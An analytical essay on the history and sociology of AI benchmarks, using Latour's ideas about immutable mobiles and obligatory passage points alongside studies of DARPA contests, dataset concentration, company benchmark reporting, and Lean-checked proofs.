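Researchers can copy a test set exactly, the scoring rule turns a model's answers into a number, and anyone can read that number in a table without having the model. Whoever keeps the leaderboard can compare the work of hundreds of laboratories at a glance. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems in AI evaluation, defines a benchmark partly by its role in a research community, which typically chooses it as a shared framework for comparing models. One can reasonably call this metrology in Latour's sense, although most people who write about benchmarks don't.

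To make a test portable, its makers have to remove whatever ties the task to one place. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) describes a human resources employee who has to find the official service date of some staff after a merger. The calculation is trivial, but the facts are spread over a handbook, a merger agreement, a consultant and several former employees, some of whom contradict one another. A benchmark normally puts everything relevant in the prompt or makes it easy to look up, and requires nobody else's approval. When the researchers had a language model examine the papers behind 522 prominent benchmarks, only 118 claimed to include any of six such organisational conditions. Two of the researchers work at Mercor, which evaluates AI, so they have some interest in finding gaps. But the model had to support every positive finding with a quotation from the paper,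 which makes the count fairly easy to check.

Scores are less stable than test sets. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* lists choices at every stage of running a test, such as how the prompt describes the task. These choices can change the result, which makes any two scores hard to compare. The scoring tool can also disappear. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) mentions RealToxicityPrompts, a standard test of whether language models produce hateful text. The test relies on an online service called Perspective for scoring, and Perspective is due to close. After that, anyone repeating an old measurement won't be able to score the results with the original tool, even though the prompts will still be available.

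The results in one row of a table may come from different models. Branford and Kraft quote Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who said in an interview that the results for Llama 4 were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Each number could be accurate and the row would still mislead readers, who assume that all the numbers describe the same model.

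Benchmarks are least like physical measures such as the metre in that they become less informative with use, because answers leak into training data and developers learn what kind of question to expect. *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (2024) calls for a discipline of "model metrology", using the word in its ordinary sense, which is narrower than Latour's. Its members would treat building and criticising tests as serious work in its own right. The paper argues that researchers have so far mostly reacted to flawed benchmarks instead of working out good practice in advance. Standards laboratories have permanent staff who check clocks and weights, whereas for years nobody could have rebuilt the MNIST dataset exactly.

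### Why American funders wanted a number

Benchmarking began as a solution to a funder's problem. Koch and Peterson trace its history using archives and 45 interviews with researchers, officials and executives. From the 1960s, the main funder of AI research in the United States was the Defense Department's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA). One of its early directors of computing held that the agency should "Fund people, not projects!" The agency gave MIT $2.2 million in 1963, and for decades it gave similar sums to a few elite universities with few conditions. Leading researchers at those universities also helped the agency plan its programmes.

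DARPA's managers had little evidence of whether the agency's money was doing any good. According to a history that DARPA commissioned, grantees kept a code of silence and did not embarrass one another in front of a manager, so he had to judge a project by the speaker's nervousness and the other grantees' faces. This worked as long as Congress and the military were patient. In the 1980s, companies sold expert systems for tasks such as medical diagnosis. These programs reason from facts and rules that specialists have written down. When they disappointed their buyers, funding for AI collapsed.

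In 1985 a DARPA manager named Allen Sears had a small budget for speech recognition, a field with a poor reputation. He proposed a contest in which teams would transcribe recordings they had not heard, and the team that got the most words right would win the grant. All the teams would have to share their methods. His colleague Charles Wayne ran the first contest in 1987, with two entries. Carnegie Mellon University's program used rules about language. The company BBN entered a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a chain of hidden states that produce sounds with probabilities learned from recordings. BBN won narrowly. The following year five more teams took part, and the statistical method won easily.

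Counting correct words is a crude measure because it ignores how much each word matters to the meaning of a sentence. Still, it settled a dispute over hidden Markov models that years of argument had not. John Makhoul, a lead scientist at BBN, told Koch and Peterson that linguists had dismissed the models as "dumb engineering". The scores don't depend on his memory, but he was on the winning side and may remember his opponents as more scornful than they were.

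Latour's terms fit DARPA well, though Koch and Peterson do not use them. Before 1987 a manager had to be in the room to read people's faces, and afterwards he could compare results from his desk, as Brahe could. Although one researcher complained that it was "like being in first grade again", researchers went along with this because they needed DARPA's money, a reason Latour would also recognise.

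Other fields, including information retrieval and computer vision, copied the format. Conferences began to hold company-sponsored contests without government involvement. According to Koch and Peterson, a record score eventually became necessary, though not sufficient, for acceptance at the main machine learning conferences. In the early years, papers often included a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of training examples, so readers could see which methods worked well with little data. Tables that show only the final accuracy have largely replaced these curves.

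### The claim of a monoculture

Koch and Peterson think this system eventually produced an "epistemic monoculture", in which researchers build ever larger deep learning models and judge them only by their accuracy on benchmarks.

For numerical evidence, they took about 90,000 papers published at 14 leading AI venues between 1993 and 2018 and searched the titles, abstracts and topic labels for words that mark five approaches to AI. They then used a statistical program to estimate how fast papers on each approach were appearing and when that rate changed. The number of deep learning papers began to rise rapidly in 2013. Papers on the other approaches kept appearing at roughly the same rate, so their share shrank as the field grew.

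That is good evidence of narrowing, but it doesn't show that other methods were abandoned. Someone in 2018 could still publish about as many papers on decision trees as before. Benchmarking is also hard to blame for the change, because contests had been running for 25 years by 2012, and several families of methods had taken turns getting the best results. Koch and Peterson answer that datasets and computers had been too small for any method to get far ahead, and that reviewers still gave credit for theory or efficiency. In their account, once graphics chips and large datasets arrived, one method could turn more resources into more accuracy, and the field, which rewarded accuracy, adopted it. Their explanation therefore depends on both the scoring system and the technology.

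*The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, another version of the study, argues in its abstract that deep learning also made benchmarks harder to do without, because people can't easily judge an opaque model by examining how it works. This seems right, and it makes cause and effect hard to separate.

A sceptic could say that a field will also narrow when one method is much better at what most people want. Answering this would take an example of a promising approach that was abandoned because it scored badly at first. Koch and Peterson don't really supply one, though they do list things large models do badly, such as explaining their decisions and using data and electricity efficiently. Researchers disagree about how much these failings matter. When Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht accepted an award in 2017, they compared deep learning to alchemy. LeCun replied that rejecting working methods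 because no theory explains them yet is like looking for lost keys under a street light after dropping them somewhere else. In their history, which stops in 2021, Koch and Peterson themselves say that perhaps the best argument for the monoculture is that it has brought the field closer to its original dream of general AI.

### Who decides what the right answer is

The sociologist Florian Jaton studies ground truths, the datasets that pair each input with the answer an algorithm ought to give. One of his examples is a collection of 32,203 photographs for testing face detection. People marked the faces by drawing rectangles around them, and four numbers record each rectangle's position and size. An algorithm loses points for finding a face nobody marked, so the people who draw the rectangles decide which faces it should find.

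In most such cases anyone can look at the photograph and see whether the rectangle is in the right place. *Groundwork for AI* (Jaton, 2023) examines a case where nobody could check the answer by looking. Some tumour mutations produce fragments of protein, called neoantigens, that the patient's immune cells may recognise and attack. Doctors hope to build personal treatments around these fragments. Researchers had written many algorithms to predict which fragments would provoke a response, but each team judged its own algorithm with its own data. A biostatistician told Jaton that, as a result, your algorithm is always better than the others, because you know how it works and can evaluate it accordingly.

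The Parker Institute for Cancer Immunotherapy, founded in 2016 with money from Sean Parker, set out to supply a common test through a project called TESLA. The organisers gave 28 teams genetic data from nine patients with skin or lung cancer and six weeks to send back ranked predictions. Some teams sent 50 candidates and others up to 100,000. Laboratories couldn't test them all, so the organisers kept 608, made up of each team's top five, as far as possible, and the candidates that appeared most often in the teams' top 50s. Checking these took about six months and, by the estimates Jaton heard, cost between $5 million and $10 million, and 37 of them passed.

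Each correct answer in this ground truth therefore cost between $135,000 and $270,000. There are so few that finding or missing one changes an algorithm's success rate by almost three percentage points. Some participants complained that the selection rule kept their good candidates from being tested because too few rival lists included them. A future algorithm scored against TESLA's list will get no credit for finding something all 28 teams overlooked.

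The tests checked whether existing immune cells from patients reacted to a candidate. In 2021 other researchers pointed out that such cells often work poorly in advanced cancer, so the tests could miss real targets, and that treatment might also trigger responses the tests would never detect. One participant in TESLA accepted that a fragment that passes the tests isn't necessarily a useful target for treatment, but kept using the data, "even if it has limits", because nothing more comprehensive existed.

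Jaton himself uses Latour's and Callon's vocabulary. He writes that whoever establishes a reference scale often becomes an obligatory passage point, and that the institute had strategic as well as scientific reasons to want to become one. He concludes that the scale of the effort and the need it met outweighed doubts about the measurements, at least for the time being. This is plausible, although it rests on 12 interviews with participants, who may think better of TESLA than outsiders do. People kept using the reference even though it was incomplete, but nothing in Jaton's account suggests they would have kept using it if its 37 positives had turned out to be contamination.

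*Pixels and Weights* (Engdahl, 2025), a doctoral thesis based on fieldwork in computer vision laboratories, follows researchers from companies and universities as they built a new benchmark from video of people's daily activities. They had to set standards for which activities to record, how to turn them into data, how annotators should describe them, and how to score a model. Groups in different places also had to agree on what the standards meant and keep to them, and Engdahl calls this less visible effort alignment work. Grinnell had to do similar work to get trappers to fill in his museum's forms properly.

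Engdahl draws mainly on a different sociological tradition, but one finding is close to Latour's idea that facts hold outside the laboratory only where someone has prepared the conditions for them. The dataset Engdahl studied is supposed to show unscripted life "in the wild", but Engdahl found that keeping everyone to the standards affected the recording itself, so what was recorded was partly arranged in advance.

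### A few datasets from a few institutions

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, tried to measure how much of the field depends on the same few tests, which case studies can't show. They used Papers With Code, a public catalogue that records which papers use which datasets. Their analysis of individual tasks, such as face recognition or sentiment analysis, covers 2,063 datasets and 26,691 papers in 133 task communities.

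They used the Gini coefficient, better known as a measure of income inequality. If a task has n datasets and xᵢ is the number of times papers used dataset i, then:

G = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all i and j) / (2 × n² × average of x)

They multiply the Gini coefficient, G, by n / (n − 1), where n is the number of datasets, to correct for small samples. The corrected value is 0 if papers use every dataset equally and 1 if they all use the same one. For example, if four datasets have 10 uses each, G is 0. If one has 28 uses and the other three have 4 each, G is 0.45 before the correction and 0.6 after it.

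By 2020 the median task was about as uneven as that second example, with a coefficient of 0.60. Koch and colleagues estimate that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020, after allowing for the size and age of each task. The trend was weaker in language processing, and whether concentration there rose or fell depends on details of the statistical model.

Part of the rise may come from new datasets that few papers use. If somebody adds a fifth dataset to the example and one paper uses it, the corrected coefficient rises to about 0.66, even though nobody has switched to the leading dataset. Researchers published new datasets throughout this period. But Koch and colleagues left out datasets that only their makers used, and including them would have made dataset use look even more unequal.

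Researchers also made heavy use of datasets borrowed from other tasks. In more than half of computer vision's task communities, at least 71.9 per cent of the datasets used in papers came from another task. In language processing the corresponding figure was below 27.4 per cent. Image generation was the extreme case, with only about 7.5 per cent of papers testing their models on data collected for that purpose. A photograph that suits testing whether a program can recognise a dog may not suit judging a generated picture of one.

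Koch and colleagues' most often repeated finding is that twelve institutions, most of them Western universities and companies, had introduced the datasets behind more than half of 43,140 recorded uses. They assigned each dataset to its last author's institution, which sometimes leaves out a partner institution, and the catalogue covers recent papers better than old ones. Neither problem looks large enough to overturn the result. They acknowledge that a large dataset can cost more than most universities can afford, and that some concentration is healthy because people have to test a benchmark repeatedly before they know how good it is. But they worry that a few wealthy organisations end up choosing the questions for everyone else.

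### What companies reported in 2025 and 2026

Since then, much of the competition has moved from conference papers to company announcements, where the pattern is almost the reverse. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) found 231 different benchmarks in the announcements of 139 models that 11 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek, released in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2 per cent were used by only one organisation, and 38.5 per cent appeared in only one release.

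The most popular benchmark, AIME 2025, consists of problems from a mathematics competition for American high school students and appeared in 46.8 per cent of the announcements the researchers analysed. The tenth most popular appeared in 24.5 per cent and the fifteenth in 16 per cent. American and European companies favoured GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but it ranked eighth among Chinese companies.

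Even when announcements used the same benchmark, they did not always present it as a test of the same ability. LiveCodeBench describes its benchmark as a test of programming, but only 53.7 per cent of the announcements that used it presented it that way. Others listed it under reasoning or the ability to act as an agent, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". The same score could therefore support different claims. Latour's immutable mobiles can't normally be reinterpreted this way. The coast on Lapérouse's map, for example, would be read as a coast by anyone who used the map.

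These figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2021, because Koch and colleagues studied what researchers use, while Baack and colleagues studied what marketing departments choose to show. Companies publish longer lists of results in model cards, technical documents that Baack and colleagues left out but Barres and colleagues used. Barres and colleagues found 166 benchmarks that at least two of five leading laboratories had reported for their flagship models. Baack and colleagues' percentages imply that two or more of their 11 organisations had highlighted only about 85. The samples differ in period and kind, but companies seem to have more measures in common than their announcements suggest.

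Most of the benchmarks highlighted in 2025 were also recent, with 71.9 per cent no more than three years old and 28.1 per cent released that year. Barres and colleagues describe a general shift from tests of a single skill, such as classifying images, to broad tests of knowledge and reasoning once models had mastered those, and then to tests in which a model acts on its own to repair software or use websites. Newer tests take their tasks from professional work.

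Companies have also become more important as suppliers of benchmarks. In Baack and colleagues' collection, 43.9 per cent of the people who wrote the benchmarks worked in industry and 39 per cent in universities, and the industry share was higher for benchmarks published in 2025. In 36 cases, an organisation reported its own model's score on a benchmark it had fully or partly created.

### Discipline and open competition

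Several critics argue that benchmarks do more than record progress. Orr and Kang (2024), in *AI as a Sport*, examine how researchers came to accept benchmark datasets as true measures, even though their makers often assemble them arbitrarily and they cover only part of the task. Alexander Campolo, as summarised by Baack and colleagues, sees announcing a "state of the art" result as an act that directs what everyone else works on next. Branford and Kraft argue that winners get citations, downloads and trust, and that these rewards go increasingly to laboratories with industrial money because competitive models have become so expensive. They describe this as a structural injustice, a harm that can arise from ordinary decisions by people who mean well.

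Some of the evidence for this hold over researchers is weaker than it appears. Baack and colleagues report that criticism doesn't seem to hurt popular benchmarks. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published evidence contradicted about 29 per cent of the chemistry and biology answers in one of these, Humanity's Last Exam, and more than 60 per cent of that year's mentions of the benchmark came later. But roughly half would have come later anyway, because July is the middle of the year. The figure shows that companies kept mentioning the benchmark, though they may still have taken notice of the criticism.

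The case for benchmarks is easiest to see in fields that lacked them. TESLA's biostatistician described a field in which every team considered itself the best, and DARPA's managers had once judged science by how much a speaker sweated. In both places, a common test let people without a reputation show publicly that they were right. Koch and colleagues, who are critical of benchmarking, list this among its advantages, noting that rich institutions pay to collect and label data that everyone else can then use. They also say benchmarks help the field agree quickly on what counts as an advance, without waiting for reviewers or theorists. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reviews the ethical and political objections, comments "All of this is true", and still treats the success of benchmarks in driving progress as undeniable.

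The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. In 2026, the price of training a model is the main thing keeping a small laboratory from the top of a leaderboard. Without public tests, the laboratory would still be poor, and it would lose its best way to show that a cheap model can do the same job as an expensive one. But the tests help only laboratories that want to do that job. If a laboratory gives up some accuracy to build a model whose decisions people can follow, the leaderboard doesn't measure what it has achieved. Branford and Kraft argue persuasively about this second kind of laboratory, but they don't count them, so it remains unclear how many there are.

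Adding benchmarks won't necessarily help, because a long list can consist of near copies. Writing about AI systems that do research, Spelda and Stritecky (2026) suggest in *How Artificial Intelligence Steers the Course of Science* that a new benchmark adds diversity if people find it hard to predict models' scores on it from their scores on existing ones.

### Whether anyone still has to pass

An obligatory passage point should be hard to go around. Smaller competitors could not reach California without Bell's repeaters. No benchmark was obligatory in this sense for AI companies in 2025, since even the most popular was missing from more than half of the announcements. A company that did badly on one test could report its results on another, or write its own.

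Of the 139 releases, 112 came with at least one benchmark score. This gives some support to the view that benchmarking in general is obligatory even if particular benchmarks come and go, but the other 27 releases count against it. A passage point that any benchmark can satisfy is also not much of a barrier. And this view makes the concept hard to refute, which was already a difficulty with Latour's account of translation.

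The same benchmark can be compulsory for a doctoral student and optional for OpenAI, because they need to convince different people. In the years Koch and Peterson describe, academics who wanted a paper accepted had to satisfy reviewers, who expected a good score on a benchmark they knew, so the academics could not choose another. A company that publishes on its own website has no reviewers. It needs to convince customers and journalists, who may be just as impressed by a benchmark they have never heard of.

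Rapid replacement weakens a passage point in another way. Latour's examples become harder to avoid as more people rely on them, because each new user makes them harder to replace. By contrast, benchmarks in 2025 and 2026 often became easier to drop as more companies trained with them in mind, because the leading models all did well on them sooner and there was less reason to report the results. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February 2026 and withdrew the recommendation in July. AIME avoids part of this problem because its organisers write new questions every year, so the competition remains useful after each set of questions is used up. The 2024 edition was still the fifth most popular benchmark in 2025, but the 2025 edition had already overtaken it.

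How easily a benchmark can be replaced seems to depend a good deal on how expensive it is to obtain its answers. Competition problems come with answers, and software tests use bugs that programmers have already fixed, so a replacement can be ready within months. TESLA's 37 answers took two kinds of laboratory experiment and several million dollars, and researchers kept relying on them after the biology behind them was questioned.

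Governments could also require a test by law. Branford and Kraft point to the European Union's AI Act, which sets requirements for the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems. If regulators allow a system to be sold only if it reaches a set score on a named benchmark, its maker will no longer be able to pick a different one. Regulators will then have to decide what to do when models have learned the test.

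## Whether allies or technical merit explain success

Most machine learning researchers would say that deep learning spread because it worked better than the methods it replaced. Someone using Latour's vocabulary would point to the contest, the labelled photographs, the graphics chips and the companies that joined in. One can accept both explanations, but Latour ruled out using technical merit to explain how a dispute ended.

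### Why Latour would not let Nature settle a dispute

Latour imagines an annoyed scientist who complains that his long account of papers, instruments and supporters leaves out the only supporter that counts, Nature. Latour tests this objection on four disputes. Schally said his chain of amino acids was the hormone as it exists in nature, whatever he might wish, and Guillemin said the same of a different molecule. Backers of fuel cells and of batteries each thought physics favoured them. Palaeontologists argued over whether dinosaurs were cold-blooded and sluggish or warm-blooded and quick, and both sides appealed to the real dinosaur. Davis counted fewer neutrinos than theorists predicted, and each side said the other had the sun wrong. In every case the appeal to Nature led to more papers and bigger instruments.

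His argument can be set out in four steps:

1. While a dispute lasts, each side says that Nature supports it.
2. Nobody can find out which side is right except through papers, instruments and experiments, which the other side can also dispute.
3. People agree on what Nature is like only when the dispute ends.
4. So an observer cannot use what Nature is like to explain how or why the dispute ended.

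Under Latour's third rule of method, Nature can't be used to explain how a scientific controversy was settled, because the settlement is what produces the accepted account of Nature. He compares Nature to a British monarch, who reads out the government's programme with the same conviction whichever party wrote it. The rule also applies to old disputes. A historian who writes that Blondlot failed because N-rays don't exist is using present-day physics, which is partly a result of settling disputes like that one. Historians call this Whig history, which explains past outcomes by saying the winners were right.

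Latour does not extend the rule to settled science. Where scientists no longer disagree, he says, "facts are facts", and a sociologist who goes on talking about interpretations looks ludicrous. His reason is that disputing a settled fact takes more resources than an ordinary citizen has, even one who is a historian. This is a strange reason to accept that water is H₂O, because someone with unlimited money and time would have no better grounds for denying it.

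### Reality as what resists

Latour defines reality as whatever resists trials of strength, which lets him do without Nature. He links the word to the Latin *res*, but this is a pun, since *res* means "thing" and is unrelated to "resist". By this definition, a new object is real if no dissenter can change its shape, at least until somebody changes the trials. Reality therefore comes in degrees and can be lost. Latour says, for example, that Diesel's engine became less real when licensees sent their engines back.

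The definition has an attraction that his critics sometimes miss. It lets things frustrate people's plans, as Guillemin's pituitary cells did.

But a claim can also survive because nobody tests it properly. The belief that beta amyloid damages muscle, which Greenberg traced through the medical literature, lasted for years largely because authors didn't mention the papers that contradicted it. By Latour's definition, the belief and Guillemin's result were equally real for as long as dissenters failed to shift them. To tell them apart, we have to ask what a well-equipped sceptic would have found, which for the amyloid claim depends on what is in the muscle fibres.

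### What people can cite and what changes their minds

Latour's first three steps are largely true of the disputes he describes. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the facts people can cite in a dispute may differ from the facts that decide its outcome.

Davis's neutrinos are a good counterexample, although Latour could not have known this in 1987. Davis kept finding about a third of the neutrinos that theorists expected. In 2001 and 2002 a detector in Canada showed that neutrinos change from one type to another on their way from the sun, and Davis's tank could detect only one type. Both his count and the model of the sun had been right. Neither side could have cited the change as an established fact in 1970, but it had been lowering his count all along, which is why better measurements and better solar models failed to end the dispute for three decades.

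Latour might reply that nobody could give this explanation during the dispute. That is a good reason for an observer of a live controversy not to say which side is right, but historians writing afterwards can use what was learned later. They explain deaths in the Black Death by a bacterium that nobody had identified before 1894. Explaining the rejection of N-rays by their absence would be circular if that rejection were the only evidence that they do not exist. But there is other evidence, including that Wood secretly removed the prism from the apparatus and the experimenter still reported the same readings.

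Latour also breaks the rule himself. He attributes the farmers' continued support for Pasteur partly to how anthrax bacilli behave at 44°C and 45°C, behavior that Pasteur's laboratory was still working out.

Some of the rule's appeal comes from its wording. Latour writes that "the settlement of a controversy is the cause of Nature's representation". If "representation" means the description of nature that people accept, he is obviously right, since people accept a description by settling their disagreements about it. But he goes on to exclude Nature itself from the explanation of how controversies are settled, which doesn't follow from a claim about descriptions.

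A weaker rule survives these objections. DNA had the same shape in 1951 as in 1953, so its shape can't by itself explain why scientists agreed on it when they did, or why Watson and Crick found it before Pauling. But a historian still needs the shape of DNA to explain why the pieces of Watson's model fitted together once Donohue had corrected him.

### Critics who disagreed with one another

In *Surely You Are Joking, Monsieur Latour!*, her 1990 review of *Science in Action*, the sociologist Olga Amsterdamska objected that Latour describes every way of winning allies in the same warlike terms, so that a sound argument and a successful trick differ only in how many people they bring over. The strength of an alliance also cannot explain success if observers can judge that strength only by seeing who won. Latour has a partial answer, because one can sometimes count in advance how many instruments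 and earlier results a sceptic would have to challenge, although relying on that count would have led to the wrong judgment about Blondlot.

Amsterdamska thought Latour gave reasons and evidence too small a role, but the historian Simon Schaffer objected that he gave microbes too large a role. In *The Eighteenth Brumaire of Bruno Latour* (1991), a review of Latour's book on Pasteur, Schaffer accused him of hylozoism, the doctrine that matter is alive. When Latour says that microbes helped Pasteur win, Schaffer argued, he takes Pasteur's word for what microbes do. Koch and others disputed Pasteur's account of his anthrax vaccine at the time, so a historian who gives the microbes a part in the story implicitly sides with Pasteur against them. If Schaffer is right, Latour broke his own rule against using the outcome of a dispute to explain it.

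Harry Collins and Steven Yearley pressed the same point against Callon's scallops in *Epistemological Chicken* (1992). A sociologist has no special competence to judge whether larvae attach to collectors. If Callon treats the scallops as actors, he has to ask marine biologists what the scallops did, which gives scientists back the authority that sociologists had been questioning. Collins and Yearley preferred that sociologists explain science by what people do and leave the scallops to biologists. Their title refers to a game in which each player tries to be the last to run out of the way of traffic. They thought sociologists had been outdoing one another in scepticism in a similar way.

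Callon and Latour replied in the same volume, in *Don't Throw the Baby Out with the Bath School!* They said their critics could imagine only one scale, running from nature to society, and wanted to explain everything from the social end. Callon and Latour wanted to study how people come to sort things into natural and social. This answers the charge that they had gone back to old-fashioned realism, but it leaves the practical problem unsolved. Anyone could see that the collectors at Saint-Brieuc were empty, but Callon had only the biologists' guesses about why. Because he reported them as guesses, his study holds up better than Collins and Yearley suggest.

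In *Anti-Latour* (1999), David Bloor rejected Latour's claim that the "strong programme" in the sociology of knowledge leaves out the material world. Bloor had founded the programme, which holds that sociologists should explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of cause. His example was Robert Millikan and Felix Ehrenhaft, who measured the electric charge on tiny particles in the early twentieth century. Millikan concluded that charge comes in equal units, and Ehrenhaft that smaller charges exist. Electrons acted on both men's apparatus, so Bloor argued that they can't explain the disagreement. He looked for the explanation in differences between the men and their scientific traditions.

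Latour replied in the same journal that electrons treated this way are present in the story but make no difference to it, which he considers the same as leaving them out. His argument seems stronger here. Millikan mostly used drops of oil and Ehrenhaft used specks of metal, so their materials differed as well as their backgrounds. Bloor's approach is also better suited to explaining why people disagreed than why most of them later agreed on Millikan's unit. But Latour's reply depends on giving things a causal role during a dispute, which is hard to reconcile with his third rule.

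Latour made his best-known concession in *Why Has Critique Run out of Steam?* (2004). An American political consultant had advised Republicans to stress the lack of scientific certainty about global warming. Latour noted uncomfortably that he too had spent years drawing attention to the uncertainty behind facts, and he wondered why he found it so hard to say simply that global warming was a fact. He admitted he had been wrong to think that one could criticise facts only by turning away from them towards the conditions that produced them, but he insisted that he had always meant to get closer to facts.

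Latour did not withdraw the third rule, and he hardly needed to, since in 1987 he had already told sociologists to be realists wherever scientists agreed. The consultant's advice exposes a different weakness. Latour's realism applies only once a controversy has ended, and a well-funded group can make a controversy appear to continue long after the evidence is in. An observer then has to judge whether the doubters have a case, and the fact that they still object is not enough to decide that.

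Latour's later work helps somewhat with that judgement. Venturini quotes his slogan "the more constructed the more real", meaning that careful work connects a fact more closely to its object. Venturini also describes Latour's later picture of science as a chain of transformations, from specimen to measurement to table to text, that a reader can follow in both directions. Whether a reader can follow that chain is a standard that *Science in Action* lacked. Greenberg's article meets this standard, unlike some of the papers he criticised.

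### Weber after 2015

If later users decide the fate of a claim, Weber's best chance of rehabilitation came in 2015, when the American observatory LIGO detected gravitational waves. Physicists had good reason to be generous and honoured him as the founder of the field, but they still did not accept his results.

The numbers explain why. The LIGO signal came from two merging black holes, and at its peak it changed lengths by about one part in 10²¹. Weber's bars were about 1.5 metres long and could register changes of very roughly 10⁻¹⁶ metres. Such a wave would have changed the length of a bar by:

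1.5 m × 10⁻²¹ = 1.5 × 10⁻²¹ m

The signal LIGO detected was more than 60,000 times too small for Weber to have noticed. Its frequency was also wrong, rising from 35 to 250 cycles a second, while Weber's bars responded best at about 1,660. LIGO confirmed that gravitational waves exist but did not support the claim that they had been shaking Weber's bars.

Weber's case is a problem for the view that true claims simply win. Physicists rejected his work in the 1970s, forty years before anyone could prove his most general claim, which was true. Latour's caution would have helped a historian writing in 1980, who might have said that Weber failed because there was nothing to find.

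This case is also awkward for Latour. He said that an object's reality lasts only until somebody changes the trials. Few trials in physics have changed as much as those for gravitational waves, yet the verdict on Weber's recordings stayed the same. Anyone who explains success by allies has to explain why gravitational waves gained so much more support while Weber's data gained none. The obvious answer is that more sensitive detectors had looked for waves strong enough for his bars to detect, and these were not arriving at anything like the rate he reported.

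### A referee appointed before the contest

Latour denies that a dispute has an outside referee while it lasts. A machine learning contest seems to have one, because the contestants accept a test set before anybody knows the result and none of them writes the answers. The scores come out while people still disagree about which method is best, as vision researchers saw with ImageNet in 2012.

Statistics gives a reason to trust such a verdict. Suppose researchers choose k models without looking at the n test examples, which are a random sample of the kind they care about. Then there is at least a 95 per cent chance that the measured accuracy of every model is within this distance of its true accuracy:

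√( ln(40k) / 2n )

With 50,000 test images, the distance is about 1.0 percentage point for 1,000 models and only about 1.3 points for a million. Researchers can therefore use a large test set to evaluate a huge number of entries, provided nobody uses the scores to design the next entry.

Machine learning researchers ignored this condition for decades. They put test sets online and repeatedly changed their models after seeing the scores. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt thinks the field was lucky that benchmarks worked anyway, and doubts that researchers understood their own method. In his view, benchmarks are reliable for ranking models. A model's accuracy often changes a good deal from one dataset to another, even when the two are similar, but the order of the models tends to stay the same. Models that do well on the tiny pictures of CIFAR-10 mostly do well on ImageNet, and the order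 also stayed the same when Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet's test set. Researchers went further with ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web material designed to resemble ImageNet in little except size. They trained the main network designs of the ImageNet years on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order.

The ImageNot results count against using Latour's account of allies as the whole explanation of success. If AlexNet's successors had beaten one another only because the field had gathered around ImageNet, their ranking should have changed on ImageNot, which had no such following. The ranking stayed the same, so some designs were better at learning to classify, whichever of the two datasets the field had adopted.

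Latour could answer that a test set isn't Nature. Paid workers supplied ImageNet's labels, its makers chose the categories, and Li's team had to persuade researchers to take part. These facts explain how ImageNet became the accepted test, but not why one method scored better on it than another. More supporters would not have corrected any of the older methods' errors on the hidden images. Latour's third rule rests on the idea that disputants can't know who is right until the dispute is over. On the narrow question of who classified the photographs better, they did know, and the losers changed their methods because of it.

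This works only when the question is narrow. A reviewer who wanted insight into vision could reject the contest without disputing any score. Hardt also thinks language models have made benchmarks less reliable. Developers train them on much of the internet, so a worse model may win because its training data happened to include more material resembling the test. He suggests training every model on the same task-specific data before comparing them, which reduces this advantage. When a benchmark combines many tasks, adding a weak model to the list can also change which of the leading models comes first, a problem familiar from voting systems. Using one model to judge others doesn't solve these problems, because such judges favour their own output. When the models being judged are at least as good as the judge, even the best statistical correction saves no more than half of the human labelling.

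### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can now use proof assistants such as Lean, which provide a stricter check than any test set. A person or an AI system writes a proof as computer code, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the ones before. Fukui (2026) points out in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* that journal referees have traditionally done several jobs. They look for gaps in the argument, ask whether the paper proves what it announces, and judge whether the result matters and whether others can understand it. Their decisions also affect who gets the credit. The kernel does only the first of these jobs and part of the second.

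Fukui, a psychiatrist, submitted a proof that no three-by-three magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A reviewer thought it was probably wrong, could not say where, and suggested writing it in Lean. With AI agents doing most of the typing, Fukui got as far as the last step, which needed a claim that the sixty-page manuscript had never proved. The manuscript had shown that certain polynomials are not squares and had assumed that their values could therefore never be squares. But t² + 1 is not the square of a polynomial, and at t = 0 it equals 1, which is a square. The episode fits Latour's definition of reality very well, because the gap resisted the proof's only supporter, who badly wanted to close it.

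In autumn 2026 OpenAI's system proved that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical object in four dimensions. Lean checked the derivation. Five physicists and mathematicians then spent weeks on the result. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write that "the hard question" is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". In early November they were comparing the formal definitions with the usual ones in physics and mathematics. They found that the theorem OpenAI had offered as a test was a little too weak to show that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

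A small slip in a definition can make a formal statement false. The Riemann hypothesis says that certain zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. The function has no finite value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere. Fukui recounts that mathematicians noticed a danger in an early version of the formal statement. If Lean's filler value at 1 had been zero, the hypothesis as written would have been false for that reason alone. The value turned out to be about −0.98, and the current statement excludes the point. When Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof of the hypothesis in November 2026, written with Anthropic's model Claude, others could compare it with a definition that experts had vetted years earlier.

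The November proof about matrix multiplication raised a milder version of the same question. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the smallest power of n that describes how many arithmetic operations it takes to multiply two large n-by-n matrices. OpenAI's system proved that it is exactly 9/4. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, compared the written theorem with the one in Lean. The written theorem covers methods that use division, while the Lean version allows only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Volker Strassen had shown in 1973 that, over infinite number systems, removing division does not change the exponent. The difference therefore matters little for the headline result, but a reader has to know Strassen's theorem to see this, because Lean's kernel checks only the Lean version.

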